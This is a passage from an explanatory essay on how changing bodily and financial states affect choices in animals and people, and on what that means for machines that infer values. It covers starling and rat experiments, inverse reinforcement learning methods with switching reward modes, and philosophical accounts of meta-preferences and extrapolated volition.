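Economists usually expect a person's preference between two options to stay the same when a worse third option is added. Marketers know that it often doesn't, and some experiments have found that such a decoy also affects animals. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) suspected that hunger, rather than a lack of stable values, explained the effect in animals.

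Rationality requires consistency only while the chooser's state stays the same. Schuck-Paim and colleagues give the example of a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later, which nobody would call irrational. An experimenter can describe the options to a person, but an animal has to learn about them by eating them, and some options can leave it hungrier than others.

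Their starlings pecked at colored keys for food. The two main options gave the same amount of food per second of waiting, and each decoy gave half as much:

| Option | Food | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 units | 10 seconds |
| Quick | 2 units | 4 seconds |
| Slow decoy | 5 units | 20 seconds |
| Small decoy | 1 unit | 4 seconds |

A 60-second pause followed each feeding. With this pause included, the slow decoy gave 5 units every 80 seconds and the small decoy gave 1 unit every 64, so the slow decoy supplied food four times as fast. Birds that trained with the slow decoy were therefore better fed.

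In the first test of this explanation, ten starlings chose between the large and quick options with no decoy present. The experimenters gave them free food to imitate what each decoy would have supplied. Hunger was enough to change the birds' preference, since they preferred the large option more strongly when they had eaten less (p < 0.008, meaning chance alone would produce so big a difference less than once in 100 tries).

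Another twelve birds, in two groups of six, each trained with the slow decoy in one part of the experiment and the small decoy in the other. In the group whose food intake was not controlled, the birds again tended to prefer the large option more strongly when they had eaten less, though the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The difference in preference also grew during each session, as the gap in total food widened. The other group got extra food so that they ate the same amount with either decoy, and their preferences showed no detectable difference (p = 0.68).

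The uncontrolled group also seemed to break two of economists' rules. When Schuck-Paim and colleagues compared choices between two options under one decoy with choices among three under the other, the quick option's share rose with a third option present (p = 0.049), and its popularity relative to the large option changed (p = 0.039). But the birds' hunger differed between the two sets of choices. Within sessions using the same decoy, when the birds were equally well fed, offering the decoy made no significant difference. The group with equal intake broke neither rule in any comparison.

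With only six birds in a group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the decoys, and Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that hunger explains every inconsistency in animals. Still, they produced an inconsistency with food alone and removed it by equalizing food, which is much stronger evidence than an explanation proposed afterwards. Hunger was a hidden context that affected the choices but was missing from the record of them. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger may also explain an earlier result with gray jays, in which birds that had collected about 25 raisins took more risks for a large reward than birds that had collected about 62. Having less food made those jays bolder, the reverse of what happened after the gift of 250 raisins.

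### Rats that come to want salt

A change in bodily state can turn something unpleasant into something an animal wants. Rats normally dislike very salty water. In an experiment that *Reward Bases* describes, rats learned that one lever appeared before a squirt of sugar solution in the mouth and another before a squirt of salt solution. The researchers then injected drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt. The rats were immediately attracted to the salt lever, although they had never enjoyed the taste that followed it.

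A machine that had learned a fixed score for each lever from the rats' earlier behavior would have predicted that they would keep avoiding the salt. The rats had no chance to learn a new value by trial and error, so their present need must have changed how they used what they already knew.

van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia*, explain such reversals with a function that never changes. If S is the body's present level of salt and S* the level it needs, the desirability of the present state is

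Y(S) = −½ (S − S*)²

The utility of eating salt is the change in Y. Suppose the body needs a salt level of 10 and a mouthful adds 3. At a level of 4, the mouthful raises Y from −18 to −4.5, a gain of 13.5. At a level of 10, it lowers Y from 0 to −4.5. The rat always tries to keep its salt near 10, and its liking for the salt lever follows from that aim.

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) extends this idea to many bodily needs at once. It defines reward as any reduction in the body's distance from its ideal state. An agent that learns from this reward also learns to prepare for needs it doesn't yet have. In one simulation, an animal learns to start shivering when it hears a bell that comes before a cold spell.

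Salt may be an unusually clear case, since *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes it as the only food known to switch between punishment and reward with the state of the body. Mathematical models of this kind can also describe wants that do the animal no good. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) multiply or shift the learned value of a cue by a factor, κ, that depends on the animal's current state. The factor makes a salt cue attractive to a rat that needs salt, and a drug cue attractive to an addict who expects little pleasure and wants to abstain. In *Neural Networks with Motivation*, Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated agent whose motivations grow until it satisfies them. When they let its motivation for one room, labeled "smoking", grow ten times as high as the others, the agent learned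 a routine built around visits to that room.

Some fixed function of a person's state will always reproduce her choices, so finding one is not enough to show that her aims stay fixed. If "frightened" or "craving" can count as circumstances, every bias becomes a conditional preference. Defenders of this view need to show that the circumstance changes what the option does for the person, as a lack of salt changes what salt does for a rat and unpaid rent changes what 100 does for the woman. Someone who craves a drug wants it more, but it won't necessarily do her any more good.

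### Values learned in an earlier state

*Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro, 2022) reviews another series of starling experiments. These experiments suggest that even a complete record of the chooser's present circumstances might not be enough for a machine to learn what the chooser values.

Starlings learned to get food by pecking one key when hungry and another when recently fed. During training, they saw only one key at a time. The key used when they were fed always gave food after 10 seconds. The key used when they were hungry gave food after 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds, depending on the version of the experiment. The birds then chose between the two keys, sometimes when hungry and sometimes when recently fed.

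The starlings preferred the key they had met while hungrier. The preference depended partly on how much longer that key made them wait, so the birds hadn't ignored the delays. But their hunger at the time of choosing had no effect on it. Kacelnik and colleagues call this state-dependent valuation learning and report consistent results in pigeons, fish and grasshoppers. In other experiments, starlings also came to prefer food they had worked harder to get.

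When both delays were 10 seconds, the keys offered the same food after the same wait. A rule based only on the options and the bird's present hunger would not predict a preference for either key. To predict a starling's choice, the machine needs data on how hungry the bird was when it learned about each key, which might have been long before the record began.

Preference for an option also depends on the alternatives present during learning. Starlings learned about two keys that each gave food after 10 seconds, one alongside a 5-second key and the other alongside a 20-second key. When later choosing between the two 10-second keys, they preferred the one learned alongside the 20-second key. They were indifferent between the two when the experimenters lengthened the preferred key's delay to 14 seconds.

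These results seem to conflict with those from the salt-deprived rats, whose present state mattered a great deal. One difference is that a lack of salt made the salt solution more useful to the rats, whereas hunger makes the food from both of a starling's keys more useful. A hungry starling could therefore want both keys more and still rank them in the same order. The decoy experiment doesn't resolve this conflict, because those starlings learned about their options afresh under each decoy and so were in much the same state when they learned as when they chose.

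Learning and present need can also work together. In van Swieten and Bogacz's basic equations, the animal's motivation, m, multiplies its learned estimate of a reward at the moment of choice. The estimate also grows at a rate proportional to m². Van Swieten and Bogacz use an m of 2 for a depleted animal and 0.2 for one close to balance, so the depleted animal learns 100 times as fast. After the same amount of training, it would have a much higher estimate of the same reward.

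People may not learn as starlings do, but suppose the woman does. Two agencies offer her identical shifts at 50. One first gave her work when she was about to lose her home, and the other when she had plenty of savings. She now prefers the first agency, even in comfortable weeks and even if it pays a little less. Her present savings and rent don't explain this preference. A machine with only that information might wrongly infer that the first agency has some advantage, such as a kinder manager, and then look for other jobs with that advantage.

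### Whether learning this way helps animals survive

A starling that waits 17.5 seconds for food it could get in 10 loses time. Kacelnik and colleagues still think the mechanism behind this choice is probably adaptive in nature, because food usually benefits an animal more when it is hungry, so it makes sense for the animal to place a high value on a source that fed it then. Outside the laboratory, a bird would rarely find two equally good sources that it had encountered at such different levels of hunger.

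McNamara, Trimmer and Houston supported this idea in 2012 with a simulation of an animal trying to survive the winter. The animal's energy reserves run from 0 to 10. At each step it uses one unit and finds zero, one or two, and it dies if its reserves reach 0. Conditions switch between good and sparse without its knowledge. It sometimes has to choose between a risky food source, which is better in good times, and a safe one, which is better in sparse times. The animal keeps a running value for each source and gives food more weight when its reserves are low. With the best setting they found, food eaten at a reserve of 2 counts about 3.3 times as much as food eaten at 8.

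Halpern and Seeman (2016), in *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?*, ran the same simulation with simpler strategies. Over a winter of 500 steps, the state-dependent animals survived just under 80 percent of the time. Animals that always took the safe source when they had a choice survived almost 91 percent of the time, about as often as animals that knew the true conditions. Animals with only two internal states, which switched between them based on what the risky source had last provided, survived more than 85 percent of the time.

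Playing safe did less well in a harsher version in which both sources were available more often. It kept about 70 percent of the animals alive, compared with about 74 percent for the two-state rule and only about 5 percent for the state-dependent rule. The state-dependent animals had learned to value the risky source highly during good times, and were slow to give it up when conditions changed.

These results show that the 2012 model can't explain why the mechanism evolved, because selection in the model's environment would have favored the simpler rules. Starlings might not be better off learning in some other way, though, since real animals have to deal with far more than two food sources of known types. Halpern and Seeman suggest that animals might use state-dependent values in new surroundings and track recent payoffs once they know the surroundings better.

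They cite a private communication from Kacelnik that would fit this suggestion. When animals meet both food sources in the same state, they begin to switch to the one that yields more. The woman's assistant could try something similar by booking her with both agencies for several weeks in a row while she has savings. If she stopped preferring the first agency, her preference was probably left over from when she needed it most. If she still preferred it, the assistant would have to find out what else she valued there.

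## Learning a separate reward for each mode

Explaining the woman's choices by fixed aims requires knowing which of her circumstances matter and how they enter her utility. Another form of the conditional view, which requires less knowledge, gives her one reward function for weeks when she has savings and another for weeks when the rent is due. A machine estimates both from her choices. Some methods also estimate when she switched between them, so nobody has to label the weeks. Researchers have tried these methods mostly on worms and mice.

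### Fed and starved worms

The roundworm *C. elegans* remembers the temperature it has been living at. A worm that was fed at that temperature later seeks it out, while a worm that starved at that temperature avoids it. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues, 2018) used IRL to work out how the worms do this.

They kept worms at 20°C, some with food and some without, and then put them on plates that had no food and were warmer at one end. Each test used 80 to 150 worms, which started in the middle of the plate at 17, 20 or 23°C, so some would have to move toward warmth to get back to 20°C and others toward cold. Software tracked the worms for an hour.

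A worm can't tell where it is on the plate. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore described its situation, s, by two things it can sense, the temperature and how fast the temperature is changing. They also allowed for inertia, since a crawling worm tends to keep going the same way. If P(s′ | s) is the probability that a worm would drift from s into s′ without steering, its actual probability of moving there is

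π(s′ | s) ∝ P(s′ | s) exp(v(s′))

Here v is the value function, the total reward the worm can expect from s′ onward minus a penalty for steering against its inertia. If a worm would drift into warmer and cooler conditions equally often without steering, and v is 1 higher for the warmer conditions, it will enter them e / (e + 1) of the time, or about 73 percent. The method looks for the v that makes the recorded movements most probable, with a regularization term that keeps v similar in similar situations.

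For the fed worms, v was highest at a steady 20°C. They favored rising temperatures below 20°C and falling temperatures above it. For the starved worms, v was lower at 20°C than at the temperatures around it, and they moved away from 20°C without using the rate of temperature change. Both groups tended to crawl along lines of constant temperature.

The two groups therefore differed in both their destination and the information they used to reach it. The value function v combines the destination, which seems like part of a reward function, with the use of information, which seems more like part of a planner. This value function seems to reflect something real about the worms. When Yamaguchi and colleagues studied fed worms without the AFD neurons, which sense changes in temperature, the preference for rising or falling temperatures disappeared from v, and the worms headed for the cold.

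The study is less informative about modes. The experimenters decided which worms would starve and fitted the two groups separately, so they didn't test whether the method could detect a mode. The fed worms had also learned that 20°C goes with food, and the starved worms that it doesn't, so both groups may have been looking for food. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that fed worms seek 20°C because they associate it with food. An experimenter could test this by feeding worms at 20°C and then starving them at another temperature just before the test.

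### Thirsty mice in a labyrinth

Later methods are designed to find the modes as well as the rewards. Four of them used the same recordings, which Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021. In these, ten thirsty mice moved freely for seven hours through a dark, tree-shaped labyrinth with 127 nodes. A port at one end node gave water at most once every 90 seconds. The entrance led to the mice's home. Ten other mice that weren't thirsty explored the labyrinth without a working port.

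Ordinary IRL would fit one reward function to all of a mouse's movements. It might find that both the port and the entrance are rewarding, but it couldn't explain why the mouse heads for the port at one moment and for home at the next.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward change over time. Their method, DIRL, builds it from a few goal maps, each of which gives a reward to every node:

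r(s, t) = α₁(t) u₁(s) + α₂(t) u₂(s) + …

In this formula, u₁(s) is the reward that the first map gives to node s, and α₁(t) is the weight of that map at time t. Each weight equals its value a moment earlier plus a small random change, so the weights change gradually. For the thirsty mice, DIRL found a map that rewards the water port and another that rewards home. The weight on the water map started high and fell, and after about six seconds home was more rewarding. For the mice that weren't thirsty, DIRL also found a home map, along with an "explore" map that rewards many nodes but not the entrance.

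Ashwood and colleagues attribute the change in the thirsty mice to satiation and fatigue. That may be right, but a mouse that has just emptied the port also has a simpler reason to leave, because it will get no more water there for 90 seconds.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) models the reward as switching between a fixed number of functions. The chance of a switch depends only on the current function. Using this method, called HIQL, Zhu and colleagues found two modes in the thirsty mice and named them "thirsty" and "tired". The mice usually began a run in the thirsty mode and ended it in the tired mode, and they seldom switched back.

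HIQL predicted the mice's moves better than DIRL did, and Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that animals switch between goals abruptly. But the comparison is not an entirely fair test of abrupt against gradual change, because HIQL also beat DIRL in a simulation where each had only one reward function. Some of HIQL's advantage therefore comes from how it calculates rewards.

Neither method can represent a mouse that leaves the port because it has just drunk there. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced SWIRL, which adds two kinds of memory. The chance of switching modes depends on where the mouse is, and the reward for a node can depend on where the mouse was a step earlier. They also used 238 stretches of 500 steps each, while the earlier studies had picked out runs that resembled one another and lasted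 only about 20 steps.

SWIRL identified water, home and explore modes in the thirsty mice. In explore mode, the inferred reward was 1.0 for leaving the port, 0.4 for staying there and 0.7 for reaching it from elsewhere. This fits the 90-second rule, which nobody had given the model. In a simulation where Ke and colleagues knew the true rewards, only the version with both kinds of memory recovered them accurately.

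With this kind of memory, the number of situations to distinguish grows quickly. Tracking two locations in a labyrinth with 127 nodes produces 127², or 16,129, situations, and each further step of memory multiplies that number by 127.

### How PRISM assigns each move to a mode

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) presents a method called PRISM, which replaces the list of past locations with a recurrent neural network. This kind of network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier items.

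PRISM assumes that at every step the animal has one of K hidden intentions, each with its own reward function, and follows the Boltzmann rule for whichever one is active. The researchers see the moves but not the intentions. They choose K, and the program then works as follows:

1. It starts with an untrained network and K arbitrary reward functions.
2. For each recorded move, it calculates the probability that the move came from each mode.
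3. It trains the network to predict these probabilities from the sequence of events.
4. It refits each mode's reward function separately, and counts each move in proportion to the probability that it came from that mode.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the results settle, which took about 140 rounds and five minutes for the labyrinth.

The probability in step 2 comes from Bayes' rule. If the animal made move a at node s, then

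P(mode k) = f_k π_k(a | s) / sum over all modes j of f_j π_j(a | s)

where f_k is the weight that the network gives to mode k, and π_k(a | s) is the probability of the move under that mode's reward function. Sheng and colleagues prove that, once the program has these probabilities, it can fit the network and the K reward functions one at a time without any loss of accuracy.

Suppose PRISM were processing the woman's record and had already settled on two modes. In the calm mode she takes the gig one week in ten, and in the scarcity mode eight weeks in ten. For a particular week, the network gives the scarcity mode a weight of 0.3. If she took the gig that week, the probability that she was in the scarcity mode is

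(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.77

The week would then count as 0.77 of a week in the fit for the scarcity mode and 0.23 in the fit for the calm mode. If she took the shift, the probability would be only about 0.09.

She took the shift in 55 weeks out of 100. An equal mixture of these two modes would fit that, but so would a single mode in which she takes the shift 55 percent of the time. The program can tell these two explanations apart only if her choices follow a pattern over time, such as several gigs in a row at the end of each month.

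Sheng and colleagues first tried PRISM on a simulated agent whose modes they knew. The agent crosses a five-by-five grid toward a far corner, and every barrier it meets adds 1 to a hidden frustration count, c. It then gives up and turns back with probability 0.15c, capped at 0.9, so the chance is 0.45 by the third barrier. A rule that depends only on the current mode can't reproduce this, because the chance of giving up rises while the mode stays the same. PRISM's estimate of when the agent gave up followed the hidden count closely.

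With K set to 3, PRISM found the same three modes in the thirsty mice as SWIRL had. In water mode, the most likely moves lead from the entrance to the port. In home mode they lead back to the entrance, and in explore mode they spread out through the far parts of the labyrinth with no single destination.

Researchers compare methods by the average logarithm of the probability that each model gives to the moves in held-back data. Scores closer to zero are better. PRISM scored −0.65, SWIRL −0.73, and PRISM with a single mode −0.87. If these are natural logarithms, the models typically gave the mouse's actual move probabilities of about 0.52, 0.48 and 0.42, respectively.

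PRISM's score may be too high, because the network's input at each step includes the move the model is supposed to predict. Suppose a model of the woman had one mode that always takes the shift and another that always takes the gig. If the network received her choice as input before picking the mode, the model would predict every week perfectly without explaining any of her choices. SWIRL avoids this problem because it weights the modes using only earlier events and the mouse's present location.

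### Robots, people and simulated agents

Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. They sorted the camera images into 2,048 types and the arm's movements into 32. With K set to 4, PRISM divided the recordings into phases, which the researchers named "approach or depart", "grasp", "carry" and "idle". These phases were consistent across objects and settings.

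The operators probably wanted to move an object from one place to another in all four phases. PRISM still gives each phase its own reward function, because it cannot distinguish a change of aim from the next step toward the same aim.

People's choices raise this problem too. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a model with switching intentions to repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to put into a common pot. A player who stops contributing halfway through may have become more selfish, or she may have wanted a fair exchange all along and noticed that the others were putting in very little. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) mentions other uses of models with several intentions in engineering and medicine.

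In *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a simulated agent instead infers its own priorities. The agent has several objectives and uses recent experience to decide how much weight to give each one at the moment. In one task it stands in line for food and can either wait or cut ahead, which saves energy but is unfair. It got the food in 40 percent of attempts, compared with 25 percent for the best alternative method. In a maze with sudden deadlines, hazards and energy shortages, it reached the goal 59 percent of the time, while an agent with fixed weights did so about 1 percent of the time.

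These results support changing priorities as a way to control an agent, but they involve no human choices. The agent's method of setting weights would also be a poor guide to a person's values. It favors weights that make its expected returns look high, and Cao and colleagues add a training term that discourages it from giving weight to objectives it can't currently achieve. Suppose the woman has no savings and her rent is 130, so neither job can save her home. The same method would shift weight from her home to her pay. But she still cares about her home, and would show it by taking the gig if someone gave her 30.

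### One want or several

A model with several reward functions can predict better than a model with one because its modes stand in for a variable missing from the data. For the mice, that variable could be thirst, which nobody measured from moment to moment. A single reward function that values water in proportion to thirst would also send a mouse to the port when it is thirsty and home when it isn't, so the water and home modes may reflect changes in thirst.

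The two explanations make different predictions about new circumstances. A fixed function of the body's salt level predicts that rats short of salt will go straight to the salt lever, as they did, but a machine that learned a separate reward for each mode would need to see some of their choices in that state before it could predict this. If someone lends the woman 30 when her rent of 80 is due, a machine that had identified a scarcity mode might go on booking the gig, because she usually takes it in that mode. But if she only wanted to pay the rent, she would now prefer the shift.

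The switch may also be in the planner. Zhu and colleagues applied HIQL to nine mice that chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. After a mouse had been choosing well for a while, the water moved to the other spout. HIQL found three modes:

- In "exploitation", the mice stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that hadn't. They chose correctly 86 percent of the time.
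- In "disengaged", they usually stayed after a success but chose at random after a failure.
- In "exploration", they switched spouts whatever had just happened.

In the other two modes, the mice were right only 64 and 56 percent of the time. They were short of water throughout, so they probably wanted it in more than one of the three modes. The disengaged mice may have stopped paying attention, and the exploring mice may have been checking whether the water had moved. HIQL gives each pattern its own reward function and assumes that the mice always follow the Boltzmann rule, so it has to represent any change in how well they pursue water as a change in what they want. If the same method were applied to a tired person, it might represent her mistakes as something she sometimes wants to make.

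DIRL has a related ambiguity because the scale of its weights also determines how consistently the mouse chooses. If all the weights fall by half, the mouse may care half as much about everything, or it may be choosing more carelessly. A longer record of the same behavior wouldn't show which is true, as one would expect from the impossibility result for inferring preferences.

Better prediction also doesn't guarantee more accurate rewards. In the frustration simulation, where the true rewards were known, PRISM predicted the agent's moves better than any other method. But Sheng and colleagues also measured how much true reward an agent would lose by acting on the recovered rewards. By this measure, an older method with a single reward function did better for the mode in which the agent pursued its goal, with an error of 2.06 compared with PRISM's 2.40. PRISM did better for the mode in which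 the agent gave up (5.60 compared with 6.74), which the older method had in effect ignored.

Brain measurements could provide independent evidence. Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to data from an earlier experiment, in which mice wandered around an empty arena while researchers measured their dopamine levels, and found five modes. In two of them, the inferred rewards were moderately correlated with dopamine (0.40 and 0.48), which suggests that those rewards reflect something in the animal as well as its movements. But even the higher correlation accounts for less than a quarter of the variation. Dopamine can also increase how much an animal wants something without increasing how much the animal likes it, so a match would show what drives the animal in that mode, which may not be what is good for it.

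### How many modes a mouse has

The four methods do not agree on the modes of the thirsty mice, although they all started from the same recordings.

| Method | How the reward changes | Modes reported |
|---|---|---|
| DIRL | Weights on goal maps drift | Water, home |
| HIQL | Jumps that depend on the current mode | Thirsty, tired |
| SWIRL | Jumps that also depend on location | Water, home, explore |
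| PRISM | A network uses the earlier sequence of events | Water, home, explore |

The difference probably comes more from how the researchers prepared the data than from the mice. DIRL and HIQL used short runs that resembled one another, and grouping similar runs together would tend to remove wandering. SWIRL and PRISM used long stretches that included wandering.

Prediction scores don't determine the number of modes either. SWIRL's best version kept improving up to four modes, but the fourth mostly split exploration in two, so Ke and colleagues reported three "for simplicity". Sheng and colleagues also chose three. They say the improvement levels off from four modes, but their figures show the score still rising, though more slowly, from −0.65 with three modes to −0.59 with four and −0.52 with six. On the robot data, the score rose from −1.81 with two modes to −0.82 with six without leveling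 off, and they reported four modes because the additional ones were too brief to name.

Zhu and colleagues chose the number of modes using a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. It favored two modes for the labyrinth, but two and three modes scored about equally well for the spouts, and they picked three because the result made more biological sense. They see this freedom as an advantage because researchers can choose how finely to divide behavior. That is reasonable for describing an animal, but if an assistant acted on the modes, splitting "scarcity" into "worried about rent" and "worried about food" could change how much scarcity influenced its actions.

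Researchers also choose the names after looking at the results. DIRL describes a "home" goal that resembles the mode HIQL calls "tired". Both names describe a mouse heading for the entrance, one by its destination and the other by a bodily state that nobody measured.

### When the rewards conflict

Even if all these problems were solved, and the woman did have two reward functions that a machine could recover exactly, the assistant would still have to decide which one to serve.

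The assistant could serve whichever mode is active. To do so, it would have to recognize her mode before she chose a job, but PRISM currently analyzes complete records afterward. Sheng and colleagues tried a version better suited to real-time use, which predicted about as well but produced reward maps that were harder to interpret. Following the active mode would also let anyone who could frighten her decide what the assistant did.

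Some decisions affect her in both modes. A contract for six months of steady shifts, for example, would bind her both in weeks when she has savings and in weeks when the rent is due. Signing scores higher than declining under her calm reward function, but it may not under her scarcity reward function. The mode she is in on the day of the offer is not a good reason to use only that mode's reward function to decide for the whole six months.

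The assistant could also average the two rewards, but they aren't on a common scale. In the calm mode, her choices favor the shift by 2.2, and in the scarcity mode they favor the gig by 1.4. If the assistant thinks there is a 70 percent chance that she is in the scarcity mode, the weighted average favors the gig by 0.7 × 1.4 − 0.3 × 2.2, or about 0.3. Now suppose that fear also makes her choices more erratic, so that in the scarcity mode she takes the gig only six times in ten. The gap in that mode shrinks to about 0.4, and the average now favors the shift by about 0.4. She may care about the rent as much as before, but the assistant would give that concern less weight because her choices were less consistent.

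The choices in each mode show only how she ranks the jobs while she is in that mode, so they can't supply the missing scale. Someone has to say how much each mode should count, and she may have her own view.

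## The view that the person's own reflection should decide

The woman could settle how much each mode should count by saying which of her choices she approves of. On this view, a choice reveals a value if she endorses it on reflection and is an error if she rejects it, whether she was calm, frightened or broke when she made it. The machine then has to learn what she thinks of her own wants as well as how she acts.

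### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this idea its best-known form in a 1971 essay, which Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, another desire. Frankfurt also needed the narrower idea of a second-order volition, which is a desire for a particular desire to move you to act.

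His example of the difference is a physician who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better. The physician wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it. If a machine asked him only whether he would like the craving, he would say yes, and the machine would be wrong to order him the drug.

Frankfurt then compares two addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in. One hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist it. He wants the drug, but he also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the second desire. The other addict may have both desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, a term that also covers young children and all nonhuman animals with desires. A wanton may be good at working out how to get what he wants, but he never considers whether he wants to act on those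 desires.

The two addicts could have identical records of drug use, so a machine given only those records would infer the same reward function for both. If it were also told about the first addict's second-order volition, it would help him quit. The second addict has no second-order volition to guide it, and most people have none about many of their choices. For example, the woman may never have considered whether she wants a rent notice to influence which jobs she takes.

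### Supplying the missing normative assumption

The impossibility theorem showed that a machine needs some premise about what counts as an error. Stuart Armstrong, who proved the theorem with Sören Mindermann, has looked for one in meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about their own preferences. The premise would be that when a person's wants conflict, the machine should follow the ones she wants to have. Behavior can't prove this premise or any of the others, but most of its content comes from the person rather than the designer.

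The machine could use the woman's own reflection to choose between explanations of her job choices that fit her record equally well. If she says she doesn't want to choose work out of panic, the machine can treat the gig's extra appeal as an error. If she says her home ought to matter more when she might lose it, the machine can treat that appeal as part of what she values.

Meta-preferences don't fit easily into a model with only a planner and a reward function, because they are partly about what the reward function should be. They can also depend on how someone asks about them. Armstrong imagines a religious believer who wants to go on believing and avoids skeptical arguments, but is sure his god would protect him from doubt if he looked into them. He would say no if asked whether he wanted to doubt his god, and yes if asked whether he wanted to learn the truth. A machine choosing books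 for him would get opposite instructions from the two answers.

Armstrong is more optimistic about loyalty to groups. He argues that many of the beliefs and preferences a group demands are means to satisfying a person's desire to belong. A machine that has identified this desire could help someone in a coalition mode keep her place in the group without encouraging her to share its hatreds. This works only if she endorses the belonging and not the hatreds, and some people may endorse both.

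People who are asked what they endorse may not know enough to answer well. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI should work out what people would want under better conditions. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

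Wants can also fail this test. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that he made up this reason and actually hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had wanted. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include the killing, and adds that he himself wouldn't help Fred with a murder in any case.

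The full proposal applies to humankind as a whole. It asks what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were, and it acts where their answers agree. Yudkowsky names three quantities that should make an AI cautious:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is.
- Muddle is how far the person contradicts herself. Someone who would refuse a banana if she got one, and complain if she didn't, is muddled about bananas.
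- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.

If the woman takes the gig only because she overrates its chance of paying, correcting her requires only a short-distance extrapolation, since she would agree as soon as someone showed her the odds. It would be a much longer extrapolation to claim that a wiser version of her wouldn't care about her home. Yudkowsky thinks people who help their friends should stay within what the friend would readily accept, because humans extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering for other people's own good.

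### Values as concepts that carry feeling

Yudkowsky says what an AI should extrapolate toward, but not what in a person's mind it should start from. Sotala offers a definition of values to serve as that starting point. He rejects bare preference because it covers only which option a person picks, not what led to the choice.

One of his examples is a test in which children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and receive the treats on whichever tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray even though they understand the rule. A model based on their choices would imply that they prefer fewer treats. Such a model also can't show whether someone likes what she picks or merely feels driven to pick it.

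A machine that knows what people prefer, but not why, also can't extend old preferences to new situations. American law once held that landowners controlled the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the airplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change was acceptable because it hardly weakened landowners' position. A machine that knew only that they preferred unlimited ownership couldn't have worked this out.

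He defines human values as concepts that group together situations in which a person has previously received rewards. These concepts acquire a positive or negative feeling, and the person comes to value them for their own sake. "Home" might be such a concept for the woman. The feeling varies with her state and surroundings, so a rent notice could make it much stronger without giving her a new value.

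Feelings can also spread to things that don't seem to deserve them. Sotala describes someone with a fear of snakes who turns down trips to the zoo, then becomes anxious about any situation where somebody might suggest one. If a learner acted on every bad feeling attached to a concept, it would help her avoid more and more of her life, so it needs some way to decide which feelings to act on.

Sotala proposes using the person's own moral reasoning. The learner would first find out what she experiences as rewarding, then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. Where her values conflicted, it would predict how she would resolve the conflict. He draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who observed that abortion may feel wrong to people when they think about the fetus and right when they think about the woman. They may go back and forth, building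 a case for each side, until one side feels right. A machine could consider many more such intuitions at once than a person can, and might suggest cases she hadn't thought of.

The learner would also apply her values to its own conduct, so it couldn't rewire her brain to make her easy to please if she wouldn't approve of that.

Sotala's definition of values is least developed for the cases that matter most to this view, where people act against their own wishes. He can represent an addict's wish to quit as a bad feeling about being a drug user, but he acknowledges that his framework doesn't fully explain why people act against such wishes. He also says that his decision to focus more on liking than on wanting is a preliminary conjecture.

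### Reasons behind preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and argue that preferences shouldn't be the target of alignment at all. A preference only ranks one option above another. People construct their preferences from values such as health, honesty or beauty, and without information about those values, a machine can't work out how a preference should carry over to new options.

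They model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another in that context, and then acts. For the woman, the values might be her pay, her home and her pride in steady work. A scarcity mode could change how she weighs these values even though she still holds all three. Sometimes no way of weighing the values settles the decision. Someone who must choose between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may find that neither option is better and that they aren't equal either.

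Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost. A general assistant is more dangerous. Suppose its reward R depends on the situation s and the context c, and it maximizes the total over time:

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + …

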